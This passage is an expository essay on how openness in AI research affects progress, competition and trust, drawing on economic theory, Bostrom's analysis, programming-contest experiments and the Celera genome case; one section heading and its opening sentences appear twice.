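# Openness in AI research and development: its effect on the speed of progress, on governance and on trust

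## What openness in AI means and why its effect on speed is disputed

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) means that an organisation shares its AI work, or information about it, with outsiders. It may share research papers, code, trained models, safety methods, plans for future systems, or the rules by which it governs itself. Every AI developer shares some of these and withholds others. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, so their choices about what to share matter to many people who work with the technology or live with its effects.

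Much of the argument about openness concerns speed. If developers publish what they find, others can build on it instead of repeating it, and the field should move faster. But a developer earns less from a result that rivals can copy, and so may spend less on further research. Economists were debating this trade-off long before AI was an industry, and they have not settled it. A separate argument concerns trust, meaning the willingness to depend on a party whose conduct one cannot fully check. Rivals, governments and the public may be more willing to rely on a developer that publishes its goals and rules, whether or not it deserves their trust.

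### What developers can share

A developer makes a model by training it. A program processes a large body of data, usually on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusts the model's weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

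A model's raw materials are therefore its data, code and weights. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. In its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James sorts models by which of these materials are available to outsiders. Outsiders get none of them with a closed model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and can use it only through the developer's own service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi, but usually without access to the training data or the full training code. Open-source AI comes with weights, code and enough information about the data for others to study the model and rebuild it. The standard example is Olmo, from the research institute Ai2.

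The difference between the last two matters for research, even though both let people run the model at home. Steen-James gives the example of researchers who studied how a model learns and forgets facts by injecting new information into Olmo's training data and checking what the model retained. Nobody outside the developer could do that with only the weights.

Real releases often fall between the categories. In his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build Olmo, puts Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes a good part, but not all, of their training data. Publishing a paper is a weaker form of openness than any of these releases. A company that launches a model often issues a technical paper and a "model card", a short description of the model and its tests. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) points out that these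 typically contain too little information for anyone to replicate the model.

Lawmakers have not agreed on what counts as open source either. According to *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from certain disclosure and documentation duties but does not extend the exemption to products that earn money. Singapore's framework calls for open-source developers to provide all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model from scratch. A model whose developer describes the data in detail without releasing it would meet the Open Source Initiative's definition but not Singapore's.

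A download also comes with a licence. Some licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, permit almost anything, while others add conditions. Lambert notes that Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement, and that Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models let Google restrict use remotely. These permissions are access rights, which let people use and modify a technology. Control rights are the power to decide how the technology will develop. A company can grant generous access and keep all the control, which exposes its users to what economists call hold-up, where the controlling party waits until others have invested in working with the technology and then exploits them.

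There have been several attempts to put openness on a single scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, proposed six levels of access, from fully closed through staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface and downloadable weights to fully open. The scale works well for models, but it has no place for a developer that keeps its weights secret while publishing its safety methods and corporate charter, or for one that releases its weights without disclosing what it plans to build next. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia University, lists other schemes, including one from the Digital Public Goods Alliance and UNICEF that covers data, model and code separately.

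The most useful description of openness for a question that covers governance as well as technology comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. It describes openness as a vector, a list of separate quantities that can each be high or low. These are openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, and an organisation's goals, plans and governance. Even the most open laboratory could go further on some of these. Bostrom suggested that it could, for example, install always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations and management meetings.

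Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. His paper still sets out most of the considerations people argue about, but it is out of date in two ways. He wrote that most leading AI developers worked with a high degree of openness, and cited the conference papers and free software of Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. Most leading laboratories now publish less; *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) dates the peak in industry's share of papers at five AI conferences to between 2018 and 2021. Trained weights, the subject of most of today's disputes, are also missing from his list. A published algorithm saves a rival some research, while published weights also save the cost of training. Releasing weights should therefore help others more than publishing a paper does, and probably puts the developer at a greater disadvantage.

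### Why sharing might speed progress, and why it might slow it

Algorithms and software are what economists call non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use of them leaves just as much for everybody else. They also cost almost nothing to copy. In the short run, if developers open up their existing work, its techniques reach more people sooner. Bostrom expected this effect to be positive but small, because so much was already public.

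However, this only describes how a technique spreads. The frontier, the best performance anyone has reached so far, may not move, even as the catch-up lag shrinks. This lag is the time between a result at one developer and an equivalent result elsewhere. Openness can shorten it a great deal while the frontier advances no faster, or even more slowly, because advancing the frontier requires new research that somebody has to pay for.

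The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms drive long-run growth partly through practices that look restrictive at the time. He called perfect competition "not only impossible but inferior" as a model of efficiency, in a line that William Lazonick quotes. On this view, users overpay firms with market power now, but the profits support progress that gives users more to buy later.

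Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) argues that once research has produced information, everyone should be able to use it for no more than the cost of passing it on, since a higher price needlessly excludes some people. But a price of zero gives nobody a reason to do the research. The more an inventor succeeds in charging for an idea, through a patent or secrecy, the more people underuse it. The inventor also cannot simply sell the idea on an open market, because buyers cannot judge its worth before seeing it and no longer need to buy it afterwards.

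Arrow disagreed with Schumpeter about monopoly, though people sometimes cite him as if he had agreed. He compared two inventors of a cost-saving process, an outsider who can license it to a competitive industry and a monopolist who alone is able to invent. The monopolist was already earning profits before the invention, so it gains only the increase, while the outsider starts from nothing and keeps the whole return. In every case Arrow worked through, the monopolist had the weaker incentive. His paper supports the claim that inventors need some way to earn from inventions, but it gives little support to a dominant firm's claim that its position pays for progress. His own remedy was for governments and other bodies outside the profit system to finance research.

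Arrow also pointed out that information is the main input to research as well as its product. The results of basic research are useful only for further research. A firm will usually profit from such research only by keeping others from using the results, and this makes everybody else's research less efficient.

Whether openness speeds up AI progress depends on two effects. The incentive effect is the change in how much developers invest when others can copy what they produce. The reuse effect is the gain in progress when others can build on a result instead of repeating it, which is called follow-on innovation. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

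### What still pays when rivals can copy

If copying removed all reward, the matter would be simple. It does not, and Bostrom goes through what remains.

The first reward that research still brings when its results are shared is the skill to use other people's results. A firm that does no research of its own often cannot understand or use what others publish. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity, and Cohen and Levinthal (1989) built a theory on it in *Innovation and Learning*. If firms do research partly to learn from competitors and universities, having more to learn can lead them to spend more on research. Knowledge that leaks to rivals, which in the traditional account discourages research, may then encourage it across an industry.

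Copying an idea takes time and effort even when the idea is public, so the originator has a temporary lead. The value of that lead depends on how long competitors take to catch up. A two-year lead can pay for a lot of research, while a two-week lead probably pays for very little. A firm can also profit from being the first to know that something has become possible, for instance by trading on the knowledge before markets react.

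An inventor may also own a complementary asset, something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a way to extract ore it could not reach before. Others may copy the method, but the company still owns its ore. Software firms give programs away and sell support for them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in AI, in which Alibaba releases the weights of its Qwen models and charges businesses for hosting and running them on its cloud service. *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* adds that wide adoption brings a firm improvements from outside and can give it more say over how the technology develops later.

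The last reward goes to researchers, who like to publish because it builds their reputation with peers and future employers. Bostrom thought this motive was strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most ability to demonstrate. A laboratory that wants to hire them has a reason to allow publication even if it doesn't care about the general good.

These rewards do not reach every developer equally. Cloud hosting, for example, is worth most to a company that already owns a cloud. Openness also has a drawback: *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* observes that publicly reusable resources can make it easier for customers to move to a competing model later. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), another economic model of the developer's decision, finds that the choice depends heavily on how far a firm is ahead of the open alternatives. A firm with a small lead may gain by releasing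 its model, while a firm with a large lead does better to stay closed and may even gain from making the open community less efficient.

If that is right, developers with less to lose from openness are more likely to choose it. Open and closed developers would then differ from the start, so any difference in their progress may not be due to openness.

### One developer's choice and a rule for everyone

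So far, "openness" could mean a laboratory's own decision or a law that binds all laboratories. Bostrom separates the two, and I think this is the most useful part of his discussion of speed.

### One developer's choice and a rule for everyone

"Openness" could mean a laboratory's own decision or a law that binds every laboratory. Bostrom treats these separately because they affect incentives differently.

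A general rule favouring openness might be a change in patent law, a regulation or a strong professional norm. It lowers what every developer can earn from secrecy, so investment may fall across the industry. But firms no longer have to work around overlapping patents, and researchers at different firms stop duplicating each other's work. Bostrom concluded that there may be no general answer to how such a rule affects the speed of progress. He thought slightly slower progress at the frontier could be worth accepting, since users would get existing technology sooner and more cheaply, but that a large slowdown would outweigh this gain over time.

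An example with invented numbers shows how openness could speed or slow progress. Suppose progress equals research spending multiplied by progress per unit spent. An industry spends 100 and makes one unit of progress per unit spent, so progress is 100. Openness then raises progress per unit spent by 20%, to 1.2. If spending drops to 90, progress rises to 108. If spending drops to 80, progress falls to 96. Progress stays at 100 if spending drops to 100 divided by 1.2, or about 83.3, so in this example openness speeds progress as long as spending doesn't fall by one sixth or more.

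The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If progress is proportional to spending, a 50% gain from reuse would make up for the loss of a third of spending. But proportionality is a strict assumption, because the last million spent on research usually produces less progress than the first. If progress grew only with the square root of spending, the same 20% gain would make up for a fall in spending of about 31%. Framed this way, the dispute is about two quantities that someone could try to measure, the gain from reuse and the loss of spending.

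Openness is more likely to speed progress when a single developer chooses to be more open than its commercial interest suggests. Its rivals keep their patents and secrets, so the reward for research does not fall across the field, and others can still reuse what the developer shares. Bostrom thought such a choice would plausibly speed progress, especially if the developer shared theory or methods rather than a product that competes directly with commercial ones. But he assumed that the money the developer gives up would otherwise have gone on consumption with no effect on technology. This assumption is a poor fit for an AI company that spends its revenue on chips and researchers, because losing income reduces the research it can fund.

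*Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Gilles Saint-Paul, 2002) gives a further reason for doubt, which applies even when the gift costs nothing. In its model, the economy grows because people invent new kinds of goods. Firms invent some of them for profit and sell them above cost. A fixed number of philanthropists invent others and give the designs away, so these goods sell at cost. The philanthropists take no workers from the rest of the economy, which makes their goods a pure gift. Every new good makes the next invention cheaper, whether or not its design is free.

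It is hard to see at first how this could do harm, and in the short run it does none: growth rises. But consumers shift their spending towards the cheap goods, profits on the others fall, and fewer people find it worthwhile to invent for profit. In the long run the economy can lose more private inventions than it gains free ones. Write $\mu$ for the price of a proprietary good divided by its cost. A small amount of philanthropy can raise long-run growth only if

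$$\mu + \mu^{-\mu/(\mu-1)} > 2.$$

With a markup of 20% ($\mu = 1.2$) the left side is about 1.53, and with a markup of 70% it is only 1.97. Saint-Paul concluded that the gift lowers long-run growth for reasonable markups, below about 70%. At higher markups it does not, because private invention is then so fast that the free goods stay a small share of the total.

How far this applies to AI depends on the model's assumption that a proprietary invention lowers the cost of later inventions by exactly as much as a free one. Free goods differ from the others only in price, so the model leaves out the reuse effect of openness, which is the main reason to expect openness to speed up AI. The model fits an open chatbot that takes customers from a paid one much better than it fits an open training method that other laboratories improve.

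Saint-Paul himself supplied the missing piece a year later. Saint-Paul (2003), in *Information sharing and cumulative innovation in business networks*, has $N$ competing firms climbing the same technological ladder, each making discoveries at a rate $\lambda$. A firm that hides a discovery enjoys a lead. A firm that shares it loses the lead, but now every firm is working on the next step, and if the others share as well it will get that step for nothing. Let $h$ be the profit from keeping a one-step lead, divided by the profit when everyone has the step. Sharing can last only if

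$$h \le \frac{r-\lambda(A-1)}{r-\lambda N(A-1)},$$

where $r$ is the discount rate and $A$ is the factor by which profits grow when all firms climb a step together. With $h$ held fixed, more firms make the condition easier to meet, the reverse of the usual free-rider problem. (In Saint-Paul's worked example with a standard demand curve, a larger network also makes a lead more valuable, and the advantage of numbers disappears.) When firms do share, technology advances at $N$ times the rate it would otherwise.

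But firms may also get stuck hiding their discoveries, because hiding is each firm's best response if it expects the others to hide. This outcome is always possible in the model. A rule or norm that made everyone share could then speed progress more than one developer sharing alone would. Bostrom, by contrast, thought a single developer's choice to share was more likely to speed progress than a general rule.

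The effect of free inventions on growth also depends on who makes them. Kiema (2005), in *Open Source Products as Nonproprietary Innovations in Endogenous Growth Theory*, rebuilt the first of Saint-Paul's models so that new products replace old ones, and the harmful effect on growth remained. But when employees of the research sector made the free inventions in their spare time, for enjoyment, those inventions raised growth for plausible parameter values, provided that research did not depend too heavily on capital. Much open-source software probably meets that condition, but frontier AI models probably do not, because training them requires huge data centres.

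Theory therefore does not settle whether openness speeds up or slows down AI progress. Openness should speed it up most where results build on each other and many groups can use them. The risk of slowing it down is greatest where a free product replaces a paid one whose profits were funding expensive research.

### The race and the question of trust

Bostrom was more concerned with how openness would affect competition among developers than with how it would affect the speed of progress. He was writing about the long term, when AI systems might match or surpass people at most things, and he expected openness to have only a modest effect on when that happens.

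He claims that openness about science and code makes the race closer. If everybody has the same algorithms, the leader is separated from the rest mainly by computing power and data, and more developers end up close to the frontier. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months after the rest of the work is finished. A developer with a two-year lead could spend those six months and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind a less careful rival. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the safeguards. The same holds for any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

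This claim needs testing, and it has at least two parts. The first is that sharing shortens the catch-up lag at the frontier, which is less certain if computing power is what holds rivals back. The second is that a developer with a comfortable lead would use it to slow down. Bostrom shows that a lead makes pausing possible, but not that anyone would pause. He also saw an advantage in a close race, since it makes it harder for one small group to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. The claim also depends on timing. If advanced AI is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today would have spread by then anyway, so openness now does little harm.

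He judged other kinds of openness differently. He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good, as long as it did not give away much else. He considered openness about capabilities a mixed case. It helps governments and the public prepare, but in a simple model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, developers who know more about each other's capabilities race harder.

He was more hopeful about openness on goals, plans and governance. Publishing these gives rivals very little to copy. It should help projects whose aims many people share, and it may foster trust. That trust could ease the pressure to cut corners on safety, because a company that expects to share in the benefits if a competitor succeeds first has less reason to rush.

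Bostrom makes this argument in a single paragraph, with no example or measurement to support it, and each step could fail. People may not read what a developer publishes, may not believe it, or may be wrong to believe it. A rival may trust a developer's good intentions and still race because a third company is close behind. Bostrom also pointed out that a laboratory that can stop sharing its code whenever it likes has made no credible commitment by sharing it now. The same must be true of a published charter that the company is free to rewrite.

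Perhaps for that reason, the measures he listed went beyond disclosure to include joint research ventures, pledges of collaboration, and developers holding stock in one another, so that each would gain from the others' success. Eight years later, Bostrom (2025) returned to the idea of ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. The paper proposed that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, should encourage wide international shareholding, under stronger corporate governance and a framework set by government. A foreign investor in such a company would have a legal claim on part of its profits, whether or not the investor believed its mission statement.

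## Programming contests that tested open against closed work

The reuse effect and the incentive effect are hard to measure in an industry because companies that share their work differ in other ways from companies that don't. Programming contests make the comparison easier. An organiser can give every entrant the same problem, let some read each other's code during the contest, and make others wait until the end.

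### A contest with three rules for sharing

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports an experiment that compared open and closed work on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems for companies and researchers. The problem, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that works out which gene segments each of 100,000 genomic sequences came from. A computer scored every submission for accuracy and speed, and entrants could keep improving their programs for two weeks.

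Of the 733 people who signed up, 44% were professionals and the rest were students. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by past TopCoder rating, divided the ranking into consecutive trios, and randomly assigned one member of each trio to each of three groups of about 244 people. In the open group, everyone could read the full code of every submission as soon as it arrived. Entrants in the closed group saw each other's scores but not each other's code until the contest ended. The mixed group followed the closed rule for the first week and the open rule for the second.

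The open and closed groups each competed for $1,000 a week. In the closed group, all of it went to the five best entries. In the open group, half went to the five best entries and half to the people whose code those winners said they had used, so naming a source did not reduce the winners' prize money.

The table gives the raw results. Final scores are on a scale where the best solution in the whole experiment gets 100.

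| | Closed group | Mixed group | Open group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile score | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group did much less work than the closed group. Its members made fewer than a third as many submissions, and in a survey that 60% answered, they reported working 10.0 hours each, against 14.1 in the closed group. If those who answered were typical, the open group worked about 330 hours in total and the closed group about 650. The evidence that openness kept people from taking part at all is weaker. On the raw counts, 46 people took part in the closed group and 33 in the open group, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 11% of the time, though Boudreau and Lakhani report that the difference becomes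 clearer after adjusting for skill.

The drop in effort probably had other causes besides the fear of being copied. The open rule halved the prizes for the best final entries, so anyone who hoped to win outright had less to gain. A different split might have produced a smaller or larger drop. People also submit code partly to find out how well it works, and reading somebody else's scored code gives them some of that information without a submission. Of the 33 active participants in the open group, 30 looked at other people's solutions, about 34 each on average.

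At least one entrant in the open group admitted holding work back until nobody else could benefit from it, according to *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation*, Joho the Blog's live notes on a talk about the experiment. The entrant won the top prize for the second week, and others shamed him for it in the forums.

The open group produced the best solution with roughly half the labour. Its 90th percentile score was also twice that of the closed group, but the high scores near the top came largely from one good solution and its copies. A tenth of 33 people is about three people, and according to Joho the Blog, Lakhani said that the five entries behind the winner were derived from it.

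The median score was lower in the open group (11) than in the closed group (13), and highest in the mixed group (24). Anyone in the open group could have copied the leader, but evidently most did not, or did not do so successfully. The best score matters more for the speed of progress at the frontier, since a field can use its best result and ignore the rest. But the medians suggest that people may not adopt a better technique just because it is available.

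### Early sharing and the range of approaches

Three experts with doctorates read all the code submitted in the experiment and recorded which of ten basic techniques each submission used. They counted each distinct combination of techniques as one approach, and found 27 approaches in the closed group and 19 in the open group.

This difference alone doesn't prove that sharing narrowed the search, because a group that submits less will usually try fewer approaches. In fact, the open group tried a new approach about once every five submissions, compared with about once every twelve in the closed group. The spread of submissions across approaches is better evidence. Two submissions picked at random used the same approach about 15% of the time in the open group and 10% in the closed group. The average participant also tried fewer approaches in the open group, 1.67 compared with 1.96.

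Boudreau and Lakhani then ranked the approaches by the best score anyone achieved with each. Every submission in the open group used an approach from the top half, which suggests that people learned from each other which directions were promising. However, the ranking is partly circular, because a group that works together on one approach raises that approach's best score.

Converging early helped in this contest because the entrants converged on a good approach. If the most promising approach in the first few days had been a dead end, they might have spent two weeks refining it. Boudreau and Lakhani therefore suggest early sharing for problems where people already know a good approach, and sharing only at the end for problems where it is valuable to try many different approaches. In AI research, making a known type of model run faster is closer to the first kind of problem, and looking for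 a replacement for it is closer to the second.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that it tried each rule only once. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but entrants in the open group influenced each other, so their 33 results are not 33 independent tests of openness. One exceptional programmer assigned to that group by chance could account for its best score and for the copies just below it. The mixed group is somewhat reassuring because it came between the other two on participants, submissions, approaches and best score. However, the three best scores would fall in this order one time in six even if the rules had no effect. Boudreau and Lakhani chose large groups over repeated trials, and they warn against concluding that early sharing generally gives better results. They put more weight on the trade-off between effort and reuse.

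### Tweaks and leaps

Another series of contests compared open and closed work repeatedly, but without random assignment. From 1998 to 2012, the software company MathWorks ran 19 week-long contests in its programming language, MATLAB. The problems were similar to finding the shortest route through a long list of cities. Nobody could compute the exact answer in the time available, and solutions could always be improved.

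Ned Gulley of MathWorks described the format in a 2004 article, available online as Gulley (2016), *In Praise of Tweaking*. A computer scored each entry on the quality of its answer and its running time. The entry and its code then appeared on a public leaderboard, and anyone could edit the code and resubmit it under their own name. If the leading program listed the numbers from 1 to 10 one by one, an entrant who knew that MATLAB handles "1:10" faster could change that line and take first place. Gulley called small changes like this "tweaks" and entirely new approaches "leaps". Contestants complained about tweakers more than about anything else, but Gulley thought tweaking was what kept contestants coming back. Winners received little besides reputation and perhaps a T-shirt.

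*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) compared the code of nearly 48,000 entries from these contests. Among the entries that took the lead, tweaks outnumbered leaps 16 to 1, but the average successful leap improved the score about 11 times as much as the average successful tweak. By these figures, tweaks produced about 60% of the total improvement and leaps about 40%.

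As in the TopCoder experiment, solutions became less varied as each contest went on. Half of all entries were nearly identical to the leading entry at the time. Miu and colleagues warn that people may keep working on an inferior solution because so much work has already gone into it, and abandon a promising new idea because it does not take the lead immediately.

### A model of refinements and fresh starts

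Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, turned the distinction between tweaks and leaps into a mathematical model. In the model, a solution has a very large number of parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1. The solution's performance is the weighted sum of these qualities. Every new attempt is either a fresh start or a refinement.

A fresh start draws a new random quality for every part. If people made only fresh starts, each of the first $n$ attempts would be equally likely to be the best of them, so the $n$th attempt would set a record with probability $1/n$. Adding up these probabilities gives about $\ln n$ records in $n$ attempts, or around seven in the first thousand.

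A refinement takes the best existing solution and redraws one part at random. If the new version of the part is better, the solution sets a record and the next refinement moves on to another part; otherwise, the next refinement tries the same part again. The first try at a part succeeds half the time. The chance that $k$ tries in a row all fail is $1/(k+1)$, because the existing version must be the best of $k+1$ random draws. Most parts therefore improve quickly, but a few take many tries. Over $n$ attempts, the average wait for a record grows roughly as $\ln n$, so refinements produce about $n/\ln n$ records, or around 145 in the first thousand attempts.

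If a share $q$ of attempts are refinements, the expected number of records after $n$ attempts is roughly

$$S_n \sim q\,\frac{n}{\ln n} + (1-q)\ln n.$$

With half the attempts of each kind and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives about 72 records from refinements and three or four from fresh starts. Refinements do so much better because each success opens up a part that nobody has worked on yet. The model depends on there always being another such part. In a mature technology where people have already improved most of the parts, the easy gains from refinement should run out.

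Yin and Wang compared the model with 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks from nine sources, including superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks, data science contests and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, new records arrived in bursts separated by long waits. The number of records grew faster than $\ln n$ but slower than $n$, and long waits tended to follow one another. The model reproduces all three patterns. This is good evidence that progress often mixes refinements with fresh starts, but most of the data are unrelated to openness.

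Openness affects the share $q$. Anyone can refine the best solution when it is public, but when it is secret, everyone except its owner has to refine an inferior solution of their own or risk a fresh start. Secrecy should therefore reduce the number of attempts that refine the best solution, and so the number of records.

### Testing the model on the MATLAB contests

Yin and Wang tested this using a change in the rules of the MATLAB contests. All code was public from the start in the six contests before 2004, but MathWorks kept it secret for the first two days of the 13 later ones. Yin and Wang compared these secret days with the same period in the earlier contests and with the open days that followed. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records over the same length of time.

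Nobody assigned contests to open or closed rules at random, and the earlier and later contests posed different problems to different people. Comparing phases of the same contest avoids this, but the open phase always comes second, when entrants know the problem better and can suddenly combine two days of everyone else's ideas. But records usually get harder to set as a contest goes on, which should work against the open phase.

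Entrants also got less feedback on the secret days. According to Miu and colleagues, they could not see even their own scores on the first day, called "darkness", and learned only how their entries ranked on the second, called "twilight". However, in MathWorks's announcement of the May 2005 contest, *MATLAB Programming Contest*, Poh (2005) wrote that scores would be visible during twilight and only the code would stay secret. A programmer who can't tell whether a change helped will make slower progress even when there is no code to copy, so some of the 2.3-fold difference may come from better feedback. The TopCoder experiment does not have this problem, because its closed group could see scores throughout.

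A third difficulty is that Yin and Wang counted records but did not measure their size. Deleting an unused line counts as much as inventing a new algorithm, and open code makes tweaks in particular easier. The averages from Miu and colleagues show how much this could matter. Suppose an open phase has 16 successful tweaks and one leap, while a closed phase has one leap and so few tweaks that the open phase has 2.3 times as many records. If a leap is worth 11 tweaks, the open phase produces only about 1.6 times as much improvement. If secrecy also encourages people to attempt more leaps, the open phase's advantage is smaller still.

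In *Rivalry and the Rules in Collective Problem-Solving*, the economic historian Paul David studied seven of the MATLAB contests held between 2004 and 2007 and found that the quality of solutions rose faster once the code was open. This supports the claim that openness did more than increase the number of trivial records, although David was also comparing early phases with later ones.

David found that people submitted more often when the code was open, the opposite of what happened on TopCoder. Gulley's account suggests this was because a tweak took a few minutes, required no understanding of the algorithm, and put the tweaker's name at the top of the leaderboard. The original author often came back to reclaim first place. On TopCoder, the problem took more work, and the prize for the best final entry was smaller in the open group. Whether openness discourages effort therefore depends on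 what people are competing for and how the rules divide the credit.

### Why record holders pull ahead

The model also implies that secrecy helps the record holder, who can keep refining the best solution while everyone else has to beat a solution they cannot see. After $n$ attempts, the record holder's chance of setting a new record with the next attempt falls roughly as $1/\ln n$, while everyone else's falls roughly as $1/n$. Ignoring constant factors, those chances are about 22% and 1% after 100 attempts, and about 11% and 0.01% after 10,000.

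Yin and Wang tested this on data science contests in which entrants kept their solutions private. Record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate over long stretches, while the rate for other participants fell roughly as the model predicts. But record holders are also likely to be more skilled, so they would probably set the next record even if everyone could read their code. Separating the effect of skill from that of access to the code would require checking whether the gap shrinks in similar contests with open code.

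If access explains a good part of the gap, that supports Bostrom's claim that openness about science and code makes the AI race closer. A laboratory that kept its best methods secret would gain the time others needed to copy them, and it could use that time to improve the methods further while its rivals worked from worse ones.

### Applying the results to AI development

Yin and Wang draw this parallel themselves, expecting open AI ecosystems to accumulate advances faster and developers outside closed ecosystems to depend more on rare leaps. Neither they nor Boudreau and Lakhani tested the effect of disclosure on frontier AI development. Yin and Wang's data include 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks, but they used these to study the general pattern of records and did not compare open with closed developers.

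The contests did not test the part of the incentive effect that matters most to an AI company, which is that copying can reduce its income. Organisers fixed the prizes in advance, so copying could change who won the money but not the total. The contests give fairly good evidence that people can make faster progress by reusing each other's work, but little evidence of how much research a company would stop funding if others could copy it.

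Attempts also cost little, since anyone with a computer could change a line of MATLAB and soon find out whether it helped. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so publishing how to train one does not let thousands of people test improvements at full scale. The contests are a better guide to work that many people can do on modest hardware, such as making a published model run faster or adapting it to a new task.

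*Agent vs. Agent*, a MathWorks blog post, describes a new version of the company's open contest in which all the players are AI agents, including an "Innovator" that prefers new ideas and a "Tweaker" that tunes other players' code. It was an informal demonstration with no closed version for comparison. But with agents as players, researchers could run hundreds of contests under open and closed rules and find out whether the open group's win on TopCoder was luck. They would learn much less about incentives, because an agent instructed to keep playing will do so however often others copy it.

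## Genes, laboratory mice and patents: what access did to later research

Economists have studied openness through natural experiments, in which some event opens up one group of technologies but not a similar group. If researchers then do more with the first group, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference measures how much openness increased reuse. The best-known examples come from biology, where public databases record which gene or mouse strain each later study used.

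### Celera's genes

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and sequencing it means working out the order of its chemical units. The publicly funded Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to sequence all human DNA, and from 1996 its laboratories posted new sequences online within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, started sequencing in 1999, published a draft of the genome in February 2001 and then stopped. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had itself sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

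In the meantime Celera controlled 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that the public project had not yet reached. Anyone could look at the data on Celera's website or order a free DVD after agreeing not to redistribute the data or use it commercially, and academics could publish research based on it. But drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of these genes had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew that the public project would release the same genes within two years, but Craig Venter, who led Celera, said they "didn't want to wait for it".

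*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2013) compared these genes with the 2,851 that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year of Celera's draft. The last column of the table shows the estimated effect of Celera's control as a share of the average for all genes, adjusted for how much scientists published on each gene between 1970 and 2000.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes | Estimated reduction |
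|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 15% |
| Genes with a suggested link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% | 35% |
| Genes with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

Part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for this by taking earlier papers into account, the gap in papers per gene shrank from 0.88 to 0.33. She summarises the results as a 20 to 30% reduction in later work, although the separate estimates vary more widely than that.

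Celera's genes might still have been less promising in ways that earlier papers did not capture, so Williams followed the same genes over time. A gene got about 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera controlled it than after it became public, a large difference given that the average gene gets 0.24. The number of papers jumped in the first year after release and stayed at the higher level. If researchers had only been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, the number would have jumped and then fallen.

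She also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it was released. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of papers a year. But a smaller share of the later group continued to have a suggested link to a trait, and the gap was about what one would expect if research on those genes had started a year late and never caught up. Celera's restrictions seem to have delayed discoveries more than they prevented them, but the delay lasted for years after the restrictions ended.

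All these comparisons are between genes, so they may exaggerate the loss to research as a whole. Suppose two equal groups of genes would each attract 100 projects, but restrictions on the first group lead researchers to move 12 of its projects to the second. The first group then has 21% fewer projects than the second (88 compared with 112), but the total is still 200. Williams cites surveys in which biomedical researchers reported some switching of this kind. The loss would then be that researchers worked on their second choice of gene, and nobody has measured that loss.

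Celera usually negotiated licences after the research was done, which could discourage firms from developing worthwhile products. By then a developer had already spent its money, so Celera could demand most of the profit. This is known as the hold-up problem. In theory, the two could avoid it by agreeing on a fee beforehand, while the developer could still walk away. If a diagnostic test is worth more than it costs to develop, some fee will leave both better off. But a developer that approached Celera early had to reveal its idea to a company that could develop the same test itself. In chemicals and pharmaceuticals generally, firms agreed only 23% of licences in advance. Celera's terms also put off some academics, who needed no licence but were unsure what they had agreed to. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

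Celera may also have sped up the sequencing itself. The public project originally planned to finish in 2005. After Celera announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome within three years, the project moved its deadline to 2003 and promised an early draft, and many observers credited Celera. Williams did not test whether Celera would have entered without the prospect of selling exclusive data. If it would not have, and the observers were right, that prospect brought the whole genome forward by up to two years while delaying research on 6% of the genes by a year or two, which looks worthwhile. Even so, Williams pointed out that a lump-sum reward might have been better, since a government could have paid Celera to release the genes at once.

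### DuPont's mice

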